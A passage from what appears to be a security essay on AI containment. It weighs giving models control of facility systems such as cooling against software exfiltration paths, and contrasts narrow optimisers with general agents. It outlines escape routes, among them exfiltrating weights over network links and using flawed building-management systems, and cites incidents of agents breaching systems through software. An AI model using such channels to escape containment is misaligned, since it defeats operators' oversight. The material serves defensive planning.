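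### Why not spend the effort on software?

On the most serious rival view, much of this argument is right, but facility links still deserve little attention because software and network paths are far easier for a model to use. These paths carry more data and vary little between sites, and models have learned a great deal about them from public code and documents. A gigabit network link, for example, could move a terabyte of weights in just over two hours.

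Past incidents support this view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went through software, as did those in AISI's test and the Claude model that reached real systems during Anthropic's exercise. No published incident involves a model using a building to get past its containment boundary. Outside attackers have also preferred familiar routes, including USB drives where there was no network. A security team with limited money would be wise to prioritise the routes that attackers have already used.

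Suppose, for illustration, that software paths carry a 5% chance of a serious failure in a year and a cooling link carries 0.1%. An engineer who cuts the software risk by a tenth in a month removes half a percentage point of risk. Spending that month eliminating the cooling link's risk would remove only a fifth as much. On these figures, a team that spent a year shielding walls while its update server remained poorly protected would be making a bad mistake.

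But this reasoning is about where to put effort, and refusing control usually saves effort. Someone has to build the link from the model to the chillers, test its limits and watch it for years. If the team can decide to leave the link out after one day of discussion, a twentieth of a month's work removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. That is four times the software project's risk reduction per month of work. Separations that take little work can be worth making even when they remove little risk. Other examples are keeping the model's network apart from the door locks and removing a microphone that nobody uses.

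A link to a building management system is partly a software path. It leads to computers with known flaws, old protocols and remote maintenance connections, all of which suit the skills models have shown in tests. People who think software deserves most of the budget should therefore count this link as part of the software problem. Their argument is much stronger against elaborate defences for physical signals. Most sites can leave those defences until the network is in good order.

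The answer also depends on timing. If a model already controls a site's cooling and removing it would take months of rebuilding, the team could reasonably fix a dangerous software route first. In the meantime, it could limit the number of permitted setpoints and test a manual shutdown, neither of which requires a new building. A team still designing its site has no such reason to delay, because a connection is easiest to leave out before anyone depends on it.

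### Narrow optimisers and general agents

The argument is much weaker against a narrow cooling optimiser than against a general AI agent. Both may use the same wires and send the same temperature settings, but the general agent could do more with them.

| Premise | Narrow cooling optimiser | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Containment is at best as strong as its least controlled channel | Holds if the optimiser is inside the boundary | Holds |
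| Control adds channels that are hard to list and monitor | Holds for a shared building network; weak for a fixed link to one controller | The same |
| The system could find and use them, and might | Fails, unless a person has tampered with it | Strong evidence of ability on networks; inclination varies greatly by model |
| Safeguards do not fully restore what was lost | Mostly fails, because ordinary safety limits suit a system that only makes mistakes | Holds for short secrets; mostly fails for damage to equipment |
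| The benefits do not require giving it control | Fails, because the optimiser is the usual source of the benefits | Holds on present evidence |

An optimiser that only searches for efficient temperatures cannot form a plan to leak a key. It still needs checks, because it can make a damaging mistake and an outsider could alter its program to misuse it. Operators can manage these ordinary engineering and security problems without treating the optimiser as an untrusted AI system.

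The distinction is harder to apply when a product combines both kinds of system, such as an optimiser with a language model that explains its choices to staff. If the language model can only read the optimiser's output, it adds little new risk to the equipment, although staff may act on what it tells them. If it can change the optimiser's goals or limits, the operators have given a general model indirect control of the plant. They should judge the combined system by the most capable part that can influence a command.

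A software update could make that change without any rewiring. Suppliers already sell agents alongside their older controllers, and an operator who approved a narrow optimiser might find that the next version can write code or use other software, which the original approval would not cover. Operators could require suppliers to declare such changes in advance, and could install each update on a test machine before giving it access to a pump.
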